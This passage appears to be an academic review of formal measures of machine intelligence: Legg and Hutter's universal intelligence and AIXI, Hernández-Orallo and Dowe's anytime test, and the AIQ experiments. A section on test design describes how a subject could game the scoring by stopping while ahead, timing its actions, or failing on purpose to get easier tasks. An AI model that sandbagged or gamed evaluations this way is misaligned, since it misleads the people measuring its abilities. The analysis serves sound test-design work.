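An agent that works out the rule after ten rounds scores almost the same as one that never does, because nearly all the reward is available before then. Scores in this environment also don't distinguish a robot with a fixed habit from one that acts at random. Other environments in E give rewards later or penalize fixed habits, and Υ combines the scores from all of them. If the shortest program for this environment were 20 bits long, the robot's score of 1/3 would add about 0.0000003 to its Υ.

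### How the measure orders agents

Legg and Hutter check their formula on agents whose ranking seems obvious. An agent that acts at random scores low because it can't use even the simplest pattern. A "basic" learner keeps a table of the average reward that followed each action after each observation. It picks the action with the highest average 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. It beats the random agent in almost every environment that has some regularity, so its Υ is higher.

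IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also ranks below the basic learner. It has a very high value in chess, but specifying the rules of chess takes a fairly long program, so chess has a tiny weight. In other environments, Deep Blue misses even trivial patterns. Legg and Hutter note that the world champion Garry Kasparov would still have been a formidable player if the rules had changed, while Deep Blue would have been useless without a lot of human help.

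The next agents fix particular weaknesses of the basic learner. One environment gives a reward whenever an action differs from the previous one. The basic learner has no record of its previous action, but an agent that remembers the last two rounds can learn to alternate. Another environment is a playground slide. In round k the agent can rest at the bottom for a reward of 2^−(k+4), or climb for no reward and slide down in the next round for a reward of 2^−(k+1). Always resting earns a total of 1/32 + 1/64 + … = 1/16, while climbing at every opportunity earns 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1/3, over five times as much. An agent that maximises only its next reward chooses to rest, so Legg and Hutter's next agent adds up its estimates of the next two rewards.

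Legg and Hutter conclude that each improvement raises Υ, which is plausible, but they argue it informally and do not compute any agent's score. An agent with a longer memory must also fill a larger table before its averages are reliable, and under the cap a slow start can lower its score considerably. The simpler learner may therefore do better in some environments, and whether those matter depends on their weights. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that for more complex agents it is usually difficult to tell which has the higher Υ. They cannot place humans on the scale either, and speculate that humans, whose brains are specialised for human senses, might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

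### Why AIXI comes top

The agent with the highest possible Υ is AIXI. The reason is easiest to see in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006), which rewrites the sum as the agent's value in a single environment ξ (the Greek letter xi):

Υ(π) = V(π, ξ), where ξ = Σ 2^−K(μ) · μ

We can think of ξ as a lottery over environments, in which simpler ones are more likely to be drawn. The agent has to act in the environment that is drawn without being told which one it is. The weights add up to less than 1, so sometimes no environment is drawn and the agent gets no reward. The agent's expected reward is its universal intelligence.

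Hutter had designed AIXI to maximise Υ, so no agent can have a higher Υ. Before each action, AIXI considers every environment that could have produced the history so far, weighting each by its simplicity and by how well it fits that history. It then works through all possible continuations and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

AIXI is still not the best agent in every environment. In one of Hutter's examples, the agent's first action sends it either to "heaven", where it gets every later reward, or to "hell", where it gets none. In one environment action 1 leads to heaven, and in the other action 0 does. The agent cannot find out beforehand which environment it is in. If these were the only environments and the first were one bit simpler, the first would have twice the weight, so AIXI would choose action 1. In the second environment it would then get no later rewards, while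 an agent that chose action 0 would get them all.

Hutter wrote that one may regard AIXI as "optimal by construction". He believed his ranking captured the intuitive meaning of intelligence, but acknowledged that there was no proof. The fact that AIXI ranks first is therefore not independent evidence that Υ measures intelligence.

Legg and Hutter also cite results about AIXI that do not involve Υ. One is that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is a weak recommendation, since the agent that chooses action 0 in the heaven-and-hell example is Pareto optimal too. In a stronger result, Hutter showed that if some general agent can eventually reach the best possible average reward in every environment of a class, an agent built like AIXI, with its mixture restricted to that class, will reach it as well.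 Such classes include many standard prediction and classification problems, but not heaven and hell, because a single mistake there cannot be undone.

Nobody can build AIXI, because K is uncomputable. Hutter also described a limited version, AIXItl, which outperforms any other agent whose program is at most l bits long and takes at most t steps per round. Its computing time is on the order of t · 2^l, which is about 10³⁰ times t when l is 100.

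### The case for Occam's razor and the case against

Both the scores and which agent scores highest depend on the weights 2^−K(μ). Legg and Hutter justify these weights by arguing that an agent sees only its history, which many different rules could have produced. To decide what to do, it has to treat some rules as more likely than others, and people generally consider it rational to favour the simplest. Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward agents for doing this.

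Legg and Hutter describe a game in which an intelligent player may do worse than an unintelligent one. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Players who answer "yes" get the note. After a dozen rounds an intelligent player has learned to say "yes", but in round 13 the questioner will shoot anyone who does. A player who hasn't noticed the pattern may say "no" and survive. For Legg and Hutter, "yes" was still the intelligent answer given what the player knew, and a good measure should reward such answers on average. Weighting games by simplicity does this, because a game that always pays for "yes" has a shorter program than one that makes an exception in round 13, and so gets more weight.

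Agents that expect simplicity score highly because the test gives simple environments more weight, but a tester could reward any other expectation by changing the weights. If most of the weight were on games that suddenly change for the worse in round 13, a player who expected the change would be rated more intelligent than one who didn't. The weights therefore need a justification from outside the test. Either favouring simplicity is part of what we mean by intelligence, as number series in IQ tests suggest, or the environments that agents actually face tend to be simple.

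The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, reject the second claim. They welcome the idea of judging decisions across a wide range of environments, but see no good grounds for thinking that a simple hypothesis or environment is likelier to be the true one than a complex one. They argue that scientists find simplicity and complexity together, as when particles combine into galaxies and organic molecules into mammals. They also consider "simplicity" a vague word that people interpret very differently, and criticise the habit of choosing one hypothesis when several plausible ones fit the evidence.

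The last two complaints are weaker against Υ. Kolmogorov complexity gives "simple" an exact meaning once someone has chosen a reference machine, although that choice brings back some of the arbitrariness. Legg and Hutter admit that the choice can change which of two agents scores higher, and later proofs showed how badly a rigged machine can distort the results. AIXI keeps every environment that fits its observations and gives each a weight, rather than settling on one hypothesis.

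The complaint about likelihood is harder to answer. Halving the weight with every bit is a much stronger assumption than a general preference for simplicity, and Legg and Hutter offer no data on the environments that agents meet. They can point to mathematical results showing that a predictor that starts with such weights will converge on the correct probabilities for any computable source of data, whether simple or complex. This is a good reason for an agent to use the weights, because more evidence will correct them, but a tester's weights stay in the score whatever environments the agent actually meets.

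Dominitz and Manski prefer to start from decision theory, which first discards every option that is not Pareto optimal. They say there is no single best way to choose among the rest. Applied to agents, this approach would leave many pairs unranked, including the two that swapped places when the weights on the maze and the card game changed.

Another objection accepts that simple environments should count for more, but not by as much as they do in Υ. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet Υ depends almost entirely on those of 100 bits or less. How much of Υ these simpler environments account for again depends on the reference machine. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, but there may also be more environments at the higher complexity. Still, any single environment above 100 bits has a weight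 below 2^−100, so mastering it adds almost nothing to an agent's score.

### Replies to other objections

Legg and Hutter presented their work at several conferences and recorded the reactions. The most common was that the work was obviously wrong, but the people who said this would not explain why. One of the two researchers once followed such a critic out of the conference centre and down the street, begging for an explanation. Other critics gave reasons, three of which concern what the formula includes.

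One objection is that nobody can compute Υ, because it contains K. Legg and Hutter reply that Υ is a definition, not a test, and compare it with the definition of randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, so in practice people run a list of statistical tests. But if randomness were defined as passing those tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that counted as random. Defining intelligence by a fixed list of tasks has the same weakness, as the Perl program that passed IQ tests showed.

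For an actual test, Legg and Hutter suggest replacing Kolmogorov complexity (K) with a computable measure such as Levin's Kt and trying the agent on a large sample of environments. If testers work through the environments from the shortest program upwards, they should reset the agent each time so that it can't learn the order. The comparison with randomness is a fair defence of the definition, but in 2007 nobody had yet used the definition to measure anything. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg looked into a practical version.

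A second objection is that Υ ignores efficiency. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, defined intelligence as the optimal use of limited resources, including time. Legg and Hutter consider an efficiency requirement either superfluous or wrong. If limits on computing are unavoidable, every real agent is already subject to them. If the limits can be avoided, it would be odd to deny that an immensely powerful machine was intelligent because it used a lot of computation. They add that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. Υ does favor agents that learn from little data, since early mistakes lower their total reward.

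They apply the same reasoning to Ned Block's look-up table. If an absurdly large table of stored answers succeeded in a wide range of environments, it would have a high Υ, and they "simply do not care" how it works inside. Dowe and Hájek had wanted to exclude such tables. The two positions differ over whether intelligence is a property of behaviour or of the mechanism behind it. Ignoring how much computation an agent uses is harder to defend in a test, where someone has to wait for its answers.

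The third objection is that the measure reduces intelligence to collecting reward. Legg and Hutter reply that the agent always seeks reward, but environments can reward different things, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle, just as a trainer can give a dog treats for any trick. They add that an agent with no goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe that intelligence. They treat consciousness, creativity and emotion in the same way. If these measurably affect performance in some environment, Υ already includes their effect, and if they don't, they are irrelevant to the aim of building powerful machines.

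They concede that placing rewards in the environment is a simplification, because the universe doesn't provide rewards. In people, something internal interprets a burnt finger as bad. But an agent with full control of its own rewards could give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent, and the cap would then apply to that system. The forum post *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* asks whether one could restate the measure with utility functions, which score outcomes directly, and prove the two versions equivalent.

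### From series to active environments

Legg and Hutter present Υ as the C-test's counterpart for active environments, where the agent's actions affect what it observes. The C-test is related to Solomonoff induction, Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction, which weights every program that fits the data by its simplicity. AIXI extends that method from predicting to acting, and Legg and Hutter argue that Υ extends the C-test in the same way. A series is then a special kind of environment, which Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe as giving no rewards and not letting the agent act until the agent has seen several symbols.

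Υ extends the C-test to a wider kind of task but scores it differently. The C-test gives harder levels at least as much weight as easier ones, while Υ gives more weight to simpler environments. Υ also lacks the C-test's rule against ambiguous series. Legg and Hutter called that rule "unrealistic and limiting" in 2006, but a year later they saw advantages in it.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had a further correction. Legg and Hutter's own table listed the C-test and universal intelligence side by side as "universal tests", although people had taken only one of them. The corrected version separates definitions from tests:

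| | Ideal agent | Definition | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive environments | Solomonoff prediction | Ability to comprehend or to infer rules | C-test; Turing test with induction problems |
| Active environments | AIXI | Universal intelligence | ? |

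## 2010: Turning the definition into a test that can be taken

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe set out to fill the empty cell in that table with a test for active environments that would work for subjects of any ability and speed. They called it an *anytime* test because it was meant to give a rough score if the examiner stopped it early and a better one if it ran longer. According to the anYnt project's *Anytime Universal Intelligence* page, Spain's education and science ministry funded the work from September 2009 to December 2011.

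Legg and Hutter had already suggested replacing K with a computable measure and testing the agent on a large sample of environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe found that this was not enough, because most environments in such a sample would be poor test items.

### What a sample weighted by simplicity contains

If a tester draws environments at random with the weights 2^−K(μ), an environment with a complexity of one bit turns up in half of the draws. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe roughly estimate that the 16 or so environments of complexity 4 or less carry about 95% of the weight. In their slides on the test, they give a share of 99.6% for the 256 environments of complexity 8 or less. Such a test would keep repeating the same few exercises. If the tester rules out repeats, the sample becomes little more than a list of environments in order of complexity, starting with the simplest. Results from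 such tiny environments are unstable and depend heavily on the reference machine.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also doubted that the weights favour the right agents. Under Υ, an agent that solves every problem below 20 bits and none above would score higher than one that does reasonably well on problems of every complexity, and they saw no clear reason to call it more intelligent. They considered leaving out every environment below some complexity L, but nobody could say what L should be. Weak subjects would also be unable to handle any of the remaining environments, and large environments take longer to give a reliable result.

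### Complex environments that are easy

A test can be easy even if its environments have a high K. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give the example of an environment that behaves without any pattern for 1,000 rounds and then repeats those rounds forever. Its program is long because it has to store all 1,000 rounds, but a subject with a good memory only needs to notice the repetition. Another environment returns the same observation and reward in every round except those whose number is a power of 2. The outcome of those rounds depends on a complicated formula, but only ten of the first 1,000 rounds are affected.

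In the paper's last example, the subject can reach the complicated part of the environment only by taking one exact sequence of n actions, and every other sequence leads somewhere simple. If there are two possible actions and n is 20, a subject acting at random has less than one chance in a million of reaching the complicated part. A subject in an environment sees only the parts that its own actions lead to, whereas a subject taking a series test sees every letter whatever it does.

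Hernández-Orallo and Dowe conclude that a difficult environment must have a high K, but that many environments with a high K will look simple to almost every subject. The first claim implies that an environment with a low K is always easy, which is doubtful. They themselves point out that Go has much simpler rules than chess, and learning the rules of a game is not the same as playing it well. Hernández-Orallo later based difficulty on the complexity of an acceptable solution rather than the complexity of the environment.

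### Repairs to the environments and the scoring

Some environments cannot distinguish between subjects because every subject earns the same reward in them. One that always returns the same observation and reward has a very short program, so it is likely to have a large weight. Another gives a reward of 1 after the first action and nothing afterwards. It satisfies Legg and Hutter's cap on total reward, but every round after the first is wasted. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore accept only *reward-sensitive* environments. In these, whatever the subject has done so far, it can still choose between two equally long sequences of at most n actions that lead to different total rewards. This excludes Hutter's heaven and hell, where only the first choice affects reward. It also excludes ordinary draughts, because some positions are lost whatever the player does. A tester could make draughts reward-sensitive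 by scoring a loss after 45 moves higher than a loss after 25.

Another fault is that Legg and Hutter's rewards are never negative, so even an aimless subject's total keeps growing. *On Evaluating Agent Performance in a Fixed Period of Time* (Hernández-Orallo, 2009) describes a game in which a robot earns 0.1 each time it presses the right one of three buttons. A robot that presses buttons at random ten times a second can expect to earn 10 in half a minute, more than the 9 earned by a robot that presses the right button every time but only three times a second.

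To fix this, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe let rewards range from −1 to 1 and require environments to be *balanced*, meaning that an agent acting at random averages zero. In one example, a white ball and a black ball lie in two of three cells, and the subject presses the button for one cell. The white ball earns 1, the black ball −1 and the empty cell 0. The white ball is in the first cell half the time and the black ball never is, so always pressing the first button earns an average of 0.5 per round. Always pressing either of the other two earns −0.25, and pressing at random earns 0. A subject that follows the white ball earns 1. Because zero means the same thing in every balanced environment, a tester can combine results from different ones. A tester can also give negative rewards without punishing the subject. An ape, for example, could get no fruit for a low reward, one piece for a middling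 one and two for a high one.

K itself needed a substitute. Levin's Kt adds the logarithm of a program's total running time, but an environment can run forever. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe instead use the slowest single response:

Kt_max(μ, n) = the smallest value of l(p) + log(longest response time in the first n rounds) among all programs p for μ

For a 30-bit program whose slowest response takes 2¹⁰ steps, the sum is 40. If the slowest response takes 2⁴⁰ steps, the sum is 70, so an environment that responds this slowly gets much less weight. Without the limit of n rounds, some environments would have infinite complexity, such as one that checks whether each round's number is prime, because the check takes longer as the numbers grow. Kt_max is computable but can be hard to compute. Tic-tac-toe takes about 40 rules in a standard language for describing games, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe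 considered finding its shortest description a challenge for the computers of 2010. For games, they suggested using the number of rules as a rough approximation.

The last repair replaces total reward with average reward per round. It requires dropping Legg and Hutter's cap of 1 on total reward, because under that cap the average over n rounds cannot exceed 1/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. In the earlier three-button example, where rewards halved every round, finding the rule after ten rounds hardly raised a robot's score. If every correct press earned 1 and the score were the average over 1,000 rounds, that robot would score 0.993, compared with 0.333 for one that never found the rule.

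Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give a small world that meets these conditions. The subject moves around a grid of nine by nine cells with two objects called Good and Evil, and its reward in each round is

r = 1/(distance to Good + 1) − 1/(distance to Evil + 1)

Standing on Good with Evil four cells away earns 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. In the simplest version, Good always moves left and Evil always moves right. A subject can wander until its reward exceeds 0.5, which happens only on Good's cell, and then keep moving left to earn an average reward close to 1. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012), in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, argue that a grid favours humans and other animals with an inborn sense of direction, and programs with built-in geometry. They replace the grid with cells joined by arrows in no fixed pattern. In this version, Good and Evil run the same program, which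 keeps the environment balanced.

### Why interactive tests are hard to run

Every candidate in a written test answers the same questions, but subjects in an interactive test soon face different situations. With two possible actions in each round, there are more than a million possible sequences of actions after 20 rounds. The examiner can still compare the subjects' total rewards, but a low total may come from poor play or from an unlucky early choice that led to a harder situation. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe left open whether one could calculate from an environment's description how success in it should depend on ability. For a written question, examiners can estimate this from the answers of earlier human candidates.

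Candidates also learn from written instructions what counts as a good answer. In an interactive test, the subject has to learn this from the rewards, which also determine its score, so it loses points while it is still working out the aim. It must also recognise the reward as a reward. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues show people a green circle with an upward arrow when they earn a positive reward. They avoided symbols such as a skull and crossbones for Evil, because people would know what such a symbol meant without learning it from the rewards.

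A person continuing a letter series can try ten rules in her head without losing a point, but an agent in an unknown environment may have to act on a guess to test it, and it loses reward if the guess is wrong. Legg and Hutter's slow explorer, for instance, outscores the quicker agent only if the test runs long enough.

In *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*, Hibbard makes the related objection that Υ counts rewards from the first step, although we give people time to learn before we judge them. He proposes a game in which the agent predicts the moves of an opponent that tries to be unpredictable. The agent passes if, from some point on, it predicts every move correctly. In the version for machines with limited memory, its intelligence is the largest m for which it passes against every opponent with at most m internal states. The time it takes to stop making mistakes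 is a finer measure. Early mistakes don't affect m, but an examiner who only watches the game can never be certain that the agent has made its last mistake.

Choosing the wrong door in round 3 can also reduce what the subject earns in every later round, whereas a wrong answer on a list of questions affects only that question. A tester could use only *ergodic* environments, in which the subject can always get back to any earlier situation. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe thought this too restrictive, since many real environments have mistakes that can't be undone, and subjects that can always recover tend to be greedier and less reflective. As a compromise, they required environments to be reward-sensitive, meaning that a subject may get stuck in a bad part of the environment for good, but its actions there must still affect its reward.

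Speed causes more trouble than it does in a written test, where the examiner sets a time limit and slow candidates leave the last questions blank. In an interactive test, a fixed number of rounds could take milliseconds with one subject and years with another. A fixed time for each action would make fast subjects wait, while a fixed total time lets them play more rounds. Hernández-Orallo illustrates the problem with students who do exercises for half an hour:

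| Student | Exercises done | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 10 | 67% |
| B | 42 | 18 | 43% |
| C | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| D, who guesses | 5,000 | 50 | 1% |

The guesser ranks first by number of correct answers, while C ranks first by the share correct, which is based on only five exercises. Hernández-Orallo argues that no formula for combining speed and accuracy suits every task and every kind of subject. Legg and Hutter had left speed out of their definition, but Hernández-Orallo and Dowe objected that an exhaustive search would then count as intelligent however long it took. In their own test, the environment still waits while the subject thinks. In Gavane's *A Measure of Real-Time Intelligence* (2014), the environment can change at any step of the agent's computation.

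Reliable scores also need long runs, because even a very able subject may at first do no better than a random one in an unfamiliar environment. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect 1,000 rounds to be enough for most environments of complexity 5, but not for very complex ones. Long runs reduce the effect of luck too. If each reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the average over n rounds typically differs from zero by about 1/√n, which is 0.32 after 10 rounds and 0.05 after 400. An examiner would therefore need about 400 rounds in a single environment to be fairly sure that an average of 0.1 was more than luck.

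### The anytime algorithm

A tester with limited time can use many environments for a few rounds each or a few environments for many rounds. Short, simple exercises suit weak subjects, and long, complex ones suit strong subjects. If the tester chose the exercises by hand for each subject, the scores would not be comparable, so Hernández-Orallo and Dowe adjust length and complexity by the same rule for everyone.

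They took the idea from *computerised adaptive testing*, in which a computer gives a person harder questions after good answers and easier ones after bad answers. Those tests rely on earlier candidates' results to determine how hard each question is, and they usually start at a medium level. The anytime test calculates complexity from the environment itself and starts at the lowest level, because the examiner may know nothing about the subject. It runs as follows:

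1. Set the total score to 0, the time slot to one microsecond and the complexity level to 1. Start an empty list of used environments.
2. Choose a balanced, reward-sensitive environment that is not on the list and whose complexity lies between the current level minus 1 and the current level.
3. If there is none, raise the level by 1 and return to step 2.
4. Let the subject interact with the environment until the time slot ends, and calculate its average reward R.
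5. Add R to the total score.
6. Set the new level to level + level × R/2.
7. Make the time slot half as long again.
8. Put the environment on the list and, if there is time left, return to step 2.
9. Divide the total score by the number of environments used.

At level 4, an average reward of 0.5 raises the level by 4 × 0.5/2 = 1, so the next level is 5. The largest possible reward, 1, multiplies the level by 1.5, and the smallest, −1, halves it. Part of a test might look like this:

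| Level | Time slot | Average reward | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 seconds | 0.5 | 5 |
| 5 | 30 seconds | 0.4 | 6 |
| 6 | 45 seconds | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| 4.5 | 67.5 seconds | 0.2 | 4.95 |

These four environments alone would give a score of 0.15. The level is not part of the score, but the same rewards determine both, so they tend to rise together when a subject does well.

The first time slots are far too short for a person to act in. The slot grows by a factor of 1.5 each round, so it takes about 35 rounds to go from a microsecond to a second (1.5³⁵ is about 1.5 million). Those rounds last about three seconds in total, but a person who can't act in them gets 0 for each. Fifty environments take about 21 minutes. A person who performed perfectly in the last 15 would score 15/50 = 0.3, while a program that performed perfectly from the first microsecond would score 1.

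Hernández-Orallo and Dowe intended speed to count, but to count for less the longer the test lasts. Its effect fades slowly because the slots keep getting longer. A whole day allows only about 60 environments, which would raise the perfect person's score to about 0.42. The early rounds also use up easy exercises. If the number of environments doubles with each level, as Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's rough counts of 16 and 256 suggest, there are only about 32 up to level 5, so a person's first real exercise would be at about level 6. An examiner who knows something about the subject may start with a longer slot, but subjects who start with different slots are no longer taking the same test.

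A second version of the algorithm counts rounds instead of time and increases the number of rounds by half for each new environment. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest giving both versions to an unknown subject. A low score on the timed version and a high one on the untimed version would indicate an intelligent but slow subject, but the untimed version can take very long with such subjects.

Hibbard objected that a measure with a finite number of environments cannot distinguish between agents above some level of intelligence. This is true of a test with a fixed sample of environments. The anytime version has no highest level, although any run still ends after a finite number of environments.

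### Stopping while ahead and failing on purpose

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe foresaw that a subject could raise its average reward by choosing when to stop, whereas leaving questions blank in a written test normally gains nothing. An agent that knows nothing and acts at random can stop with a good average if its first reward is positive. Otherwise it can keep acting, very fast, until its average rises above zero, and then stop. Hernández-Orallo notes that if the only rewards are 1 and −1, such an agent can expect an average of up to 0.58 in a balanced environment, where random behaviour should earn 0.

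Their remedy is to ignore some of the most recent rewards if the subject has been idle. The average covers only the first n* rewards, where

n* = (number of actions) × (time of the last action) / (length of the slot), rounded down

Suppose an agent receives rewards of −1, −1, 1, 1, 1 in the first five seconds of a ten-second slot and then stops. Its plain average is 0.2, but n* is 5 × 5/10 = 2.5, rounded down to 2, so only the first two rewards count and its score is −1. An agent that stops after one lucky action has an n* of 0 and scores 0.

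Hernández-Orallo proved that, with this kind of average, an agent acting at random in a balanced environment cannot keep a positive score indefinitely by stopping. The proof assumes that the agent doesn't know when the slot will end, but in the anytime test the slots grow by a fixed factor, so a programmer who knows the rules can calculate when each one ends. An agent could then act at random until it was ahead, wait, and act once more just before the end. Because the last action comes so late, n* leaves out only that action's reward, and the agent keeps its lucky average. Slots of unpredictable length would prevent this.

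An agent can also exploit timing without stopping, by slowing down whenever its current average is higher than the average it expects after its next action. Hernández-Orallo showed that no timing strategy is best in every balanced environment, and he accepted good timing as part of what the test measures.

A subject might also fail on purpose to get easier environments. Suppose the level rose by one after any positive reward and fell by one after any negative reward. A subject could then earn nearly 1 in an easy environment, deliberately earn −0.01 in the next, and return to the easy level. It would average about 0.5 without attempting anything hard. Step 6 lowers this average by changing the level in proportion to the reward. A reward of 1 multiplies the level by 1.5, and returning to the old level takes a reward of −2/3, for an average of 1/6. Easy environments also run out eventually,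 since the test never repeats one.

These rules reduce the gain from failing on purpose but do not remove it. A subject might be able to earn any reward in environments up to level 12 but always get 0 above that. If it always does its best, it soon passes level 12 and earns nothing more, so its average sinks towards 0. If it wins at level 8 and deliberately loses at level 12, it can keep averaging 1/6. By the same rough counts, level 8 alone has more than 100 environments, which is more than a full day's test would use. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe would expect a subject that always does its best to keep earning something above level 12, because complex environments contain simple parts, but they had no measurements of how much.

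They also left open how long the test would have to be to assess a person or an ape well. The first prototype could not be used to find out because, as Insa-Cabrera and colleagues acknowledge, it did not adapt its complexity to the subject.

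## 2011–2018: What happened when the tests were run

In 2011 two groups ran interactive tests that were simpler than the anytime test. Legg and Joel Veness, then at the University of Alberta, wrote a practical approximation of Υ and used it to score six programs. In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave twenty people and a standard learning algorithm the same short test.

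### Drawing environments at random

Since K is uncomputable, Legg and Veness let chance set the weights. If a tester tosses a coin for each bit of a program until the program is complete, any particular program of l bits turns up with probability 2^−l. Simple environments therefore come up more often without anyone measuring their complexity, and the score is a plain average:

AIQ(π) = (V₁ + V₂ + … + V_N) / N

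N is the number of programs in the sample, and each V is the agent's average reward per round with one of them. AIQ stands for Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, although the two researchers admit it isn't a quotient.

The weights differ slightly from those in Υ, because every program that produces an environment adds to its chance of being chosen, not just the shortest. In return, the tester avoids an enormous search. Finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program for the C-test meant running more than 2 trillion programs, and many AIQ programs are longer. But the tester knows the length of only one program for each environment, and a much shorter one may exist. AIQ is therefore less suited than the C-test to showing how success changes with complexity.

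Legg and Veness used an extended version of BF, Urban Müller's eight-instruction programming language, as their reference machine. A BF program works on a tape of cells, each holding one symbol. The instructions move along the tape, raise or lower the current symbol by one, read or write a symbol, or repeat a stretch of code until the current symbol is 0. Any string of instructions is a valid program, so a tester can generate programs one instruction at a time until the end marker comes up. Legg and Veness added an instruction that puts a random symbol on the tape so that environments could involve chance.

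In each round, the program can read the agent's latest action and earlier ones. The first symbol it writes becomes the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the next becomes the observation. For example, `,+.#` means "read the action, add one, write the result, end". With five symbols, numbered 0 to 4, adding one to 4 gives 0 again. If the symbols stand for evenly spaced rewards, the agent's choices pay as follows:

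| Action | Symbol written | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −50 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 50 |
| 3 | 4 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | −100 |

An agent that discovers action 3 and keeps choosing it earns 100 per round, while random actions average 0. In other programs, random actions average above or below 0, so an extra bit at the start of each program determines whether to reverse the sign of all its rewards. Both values of the bit are equally likely, which gives a random agent an AIQ of 0, the baseline that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had recommended.

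Some programs never stop running, so Legg and Veness discarded any that needed more than 1,000 steps of computation in a single round. They also ended a round as soon as the program tried to write more symbols than the reward and observation required. With this rule, about 90% of programs stayed within the 1,000-step limit. They rejected programs that lacked an instruction to read or an instruction to write, and deleted code with no effect, such as a plus followed directly by a minus.

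They ran every program for a fixed number of rounds and counted all rounds equally. They could not keep Υ's cap on total reward, because a tester cannot know whether a random program will exceed it. They could have discounted later rewards, but that would have given the least weight to late rounds, when the agent has learned the most.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had warned that a sample weighted by simplicity would consist almost entirely of tiny environments, but the BF programs were more varied. Of 200,000 usable programs, almost 40% had 10 symbols or fewer, but a significant share had 20 or more. The extended language has ten symbols including the end marker, and if all ten are equally likely, a random string has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of reaching 20 symbols without the marker. Legg and Veness found programs of fewer than five symbols uninteresting and many of those with 30 incomprehensible.

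A precise average takes many runs, so they also used several statistical shortcuts. They sorted programs into groups by features such as length, drew more from the groups where scores varied most, and corrected the average for the uneven sampling. This made the test about four times as efficient. They also ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so lucky and unlucky draws partly cancelled out. When comparing two versions of an agent, a tester can use the same programs for both, so neither gets an easier sample.

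### Six agents on one machine

Legg and Veness tested their agents on a machine with five symbols. They used 10,000 sampled programs per test, except for the much slower MC-AIXI, and searched for the best settings of each agent. In episodes of 100,000 rounds, the agents finished in the order that the two researchers had expected:

| Place | Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MC-AIXI | Learns to predict what follows its recent history, then simulates possible futures |
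| 2 | HLQ(λ) | Works like Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
| 3 | Q(λ) | Works like Q(0), but also credits earlier actions for a reward |
| 4 | Q(0) | Keeps a table of the long-term reward it expects from each action in each situation |
| 5 | Freq | Usually picks the action with the best average reward so far and ignores observations |
| 6 | Random | Picks any action with equal probability |

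The three agents in the middle are versions of Q-learning, a standard method from 1989. MC-AIXI is a practical approximation of AIXI.

In shorter episodes all the learning agents scored lower, since they had less time to learn. Their order stayed the same except that MC-AIXI, which learns slowly because its model of the world is complex, no longer ranked first. Legg and Veness tried without success to modify MC-AIXI so that it also scored well in short episodes. Which agent counts as the most intelligent therefore depends on episode length, even on a single reference machine.

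The two researchers then varied the machine. Tapes with 2, 10 or 20 symbols gave qualitatively the same results, although larger tapes slowed learning. So did using more cells for the observation, or writing the observation before the reward. Raising the computation limit had no measurable effect, and discounting gave results like those of shorter episodes. They also varied MC-AIXI itself. More simulations per action raised its score, but using more of its history stopped helping at a depth of about 8.

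Legg and Veness reasonably concluded that AIQ behaves sensibly, but the expected ranking of the agents came from the same theory as the test. Three of the agents are refinements of one method, and MC-AIXI approximates the agent that Hutter designed to maximise Υ. The ranking is therefore better evidence that AIQ approximates Υ than that Υ measures intelligence. Legg and Veness acknowledge that no experiment can show that an intelligence test is correct.

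The results also come from a single programming language, BF. On a machine resembling Lisp, which is built around lists, environments that are easy to describe with lists would have shorter programs and so appear more often. On a machine resembling Prolog, which is built around logical rules, the same would be true of environments with a logical structure. Legg and Veness were somewhat encouraged that BF was "the first and only reference machine that we tried". This rules out the possibility that they tried many machines and reported only the one that worked. But all their variations were small changes to BF, so they could not show how a very different machine would affect the results.

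### Twenty people against Q-learning

No person could take AIQ at this scale, because at four seconds per action, 10,000 environments of 100,000 rounds each would take about 127 years. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues designed their test to last about 20 minutes. They used the world of cells and arrows from their project, in which a subject earns a reward by landing on the same cell as Good and a penalty by landing on the same cell as Evil. Good and Evil repeat the same sequence of moves, such as 201210200, where 0 means staying put and the other digits stand for different arrows. The subject, Good and Evil all move at once, so the subject has to work out which symbol is Good and where it will go next.

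The group also tested programs alone in this kind of world, in much longer runs, and got reasonable results. *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2011) compared Q-learning with three simple agents. In one eight-cell environment, after 10,000 rounds, a random agent averaged about 0, an agent that followed Good whenever Good was in an adjacent cell averaged about 0.5, Q-learning reached about 0.63, and an "oracle" that could see Good's next move reached about 0.83. Over many random environments, Q-learning again overtook the follower, but slowly, and it did worse as the environments became more complex.

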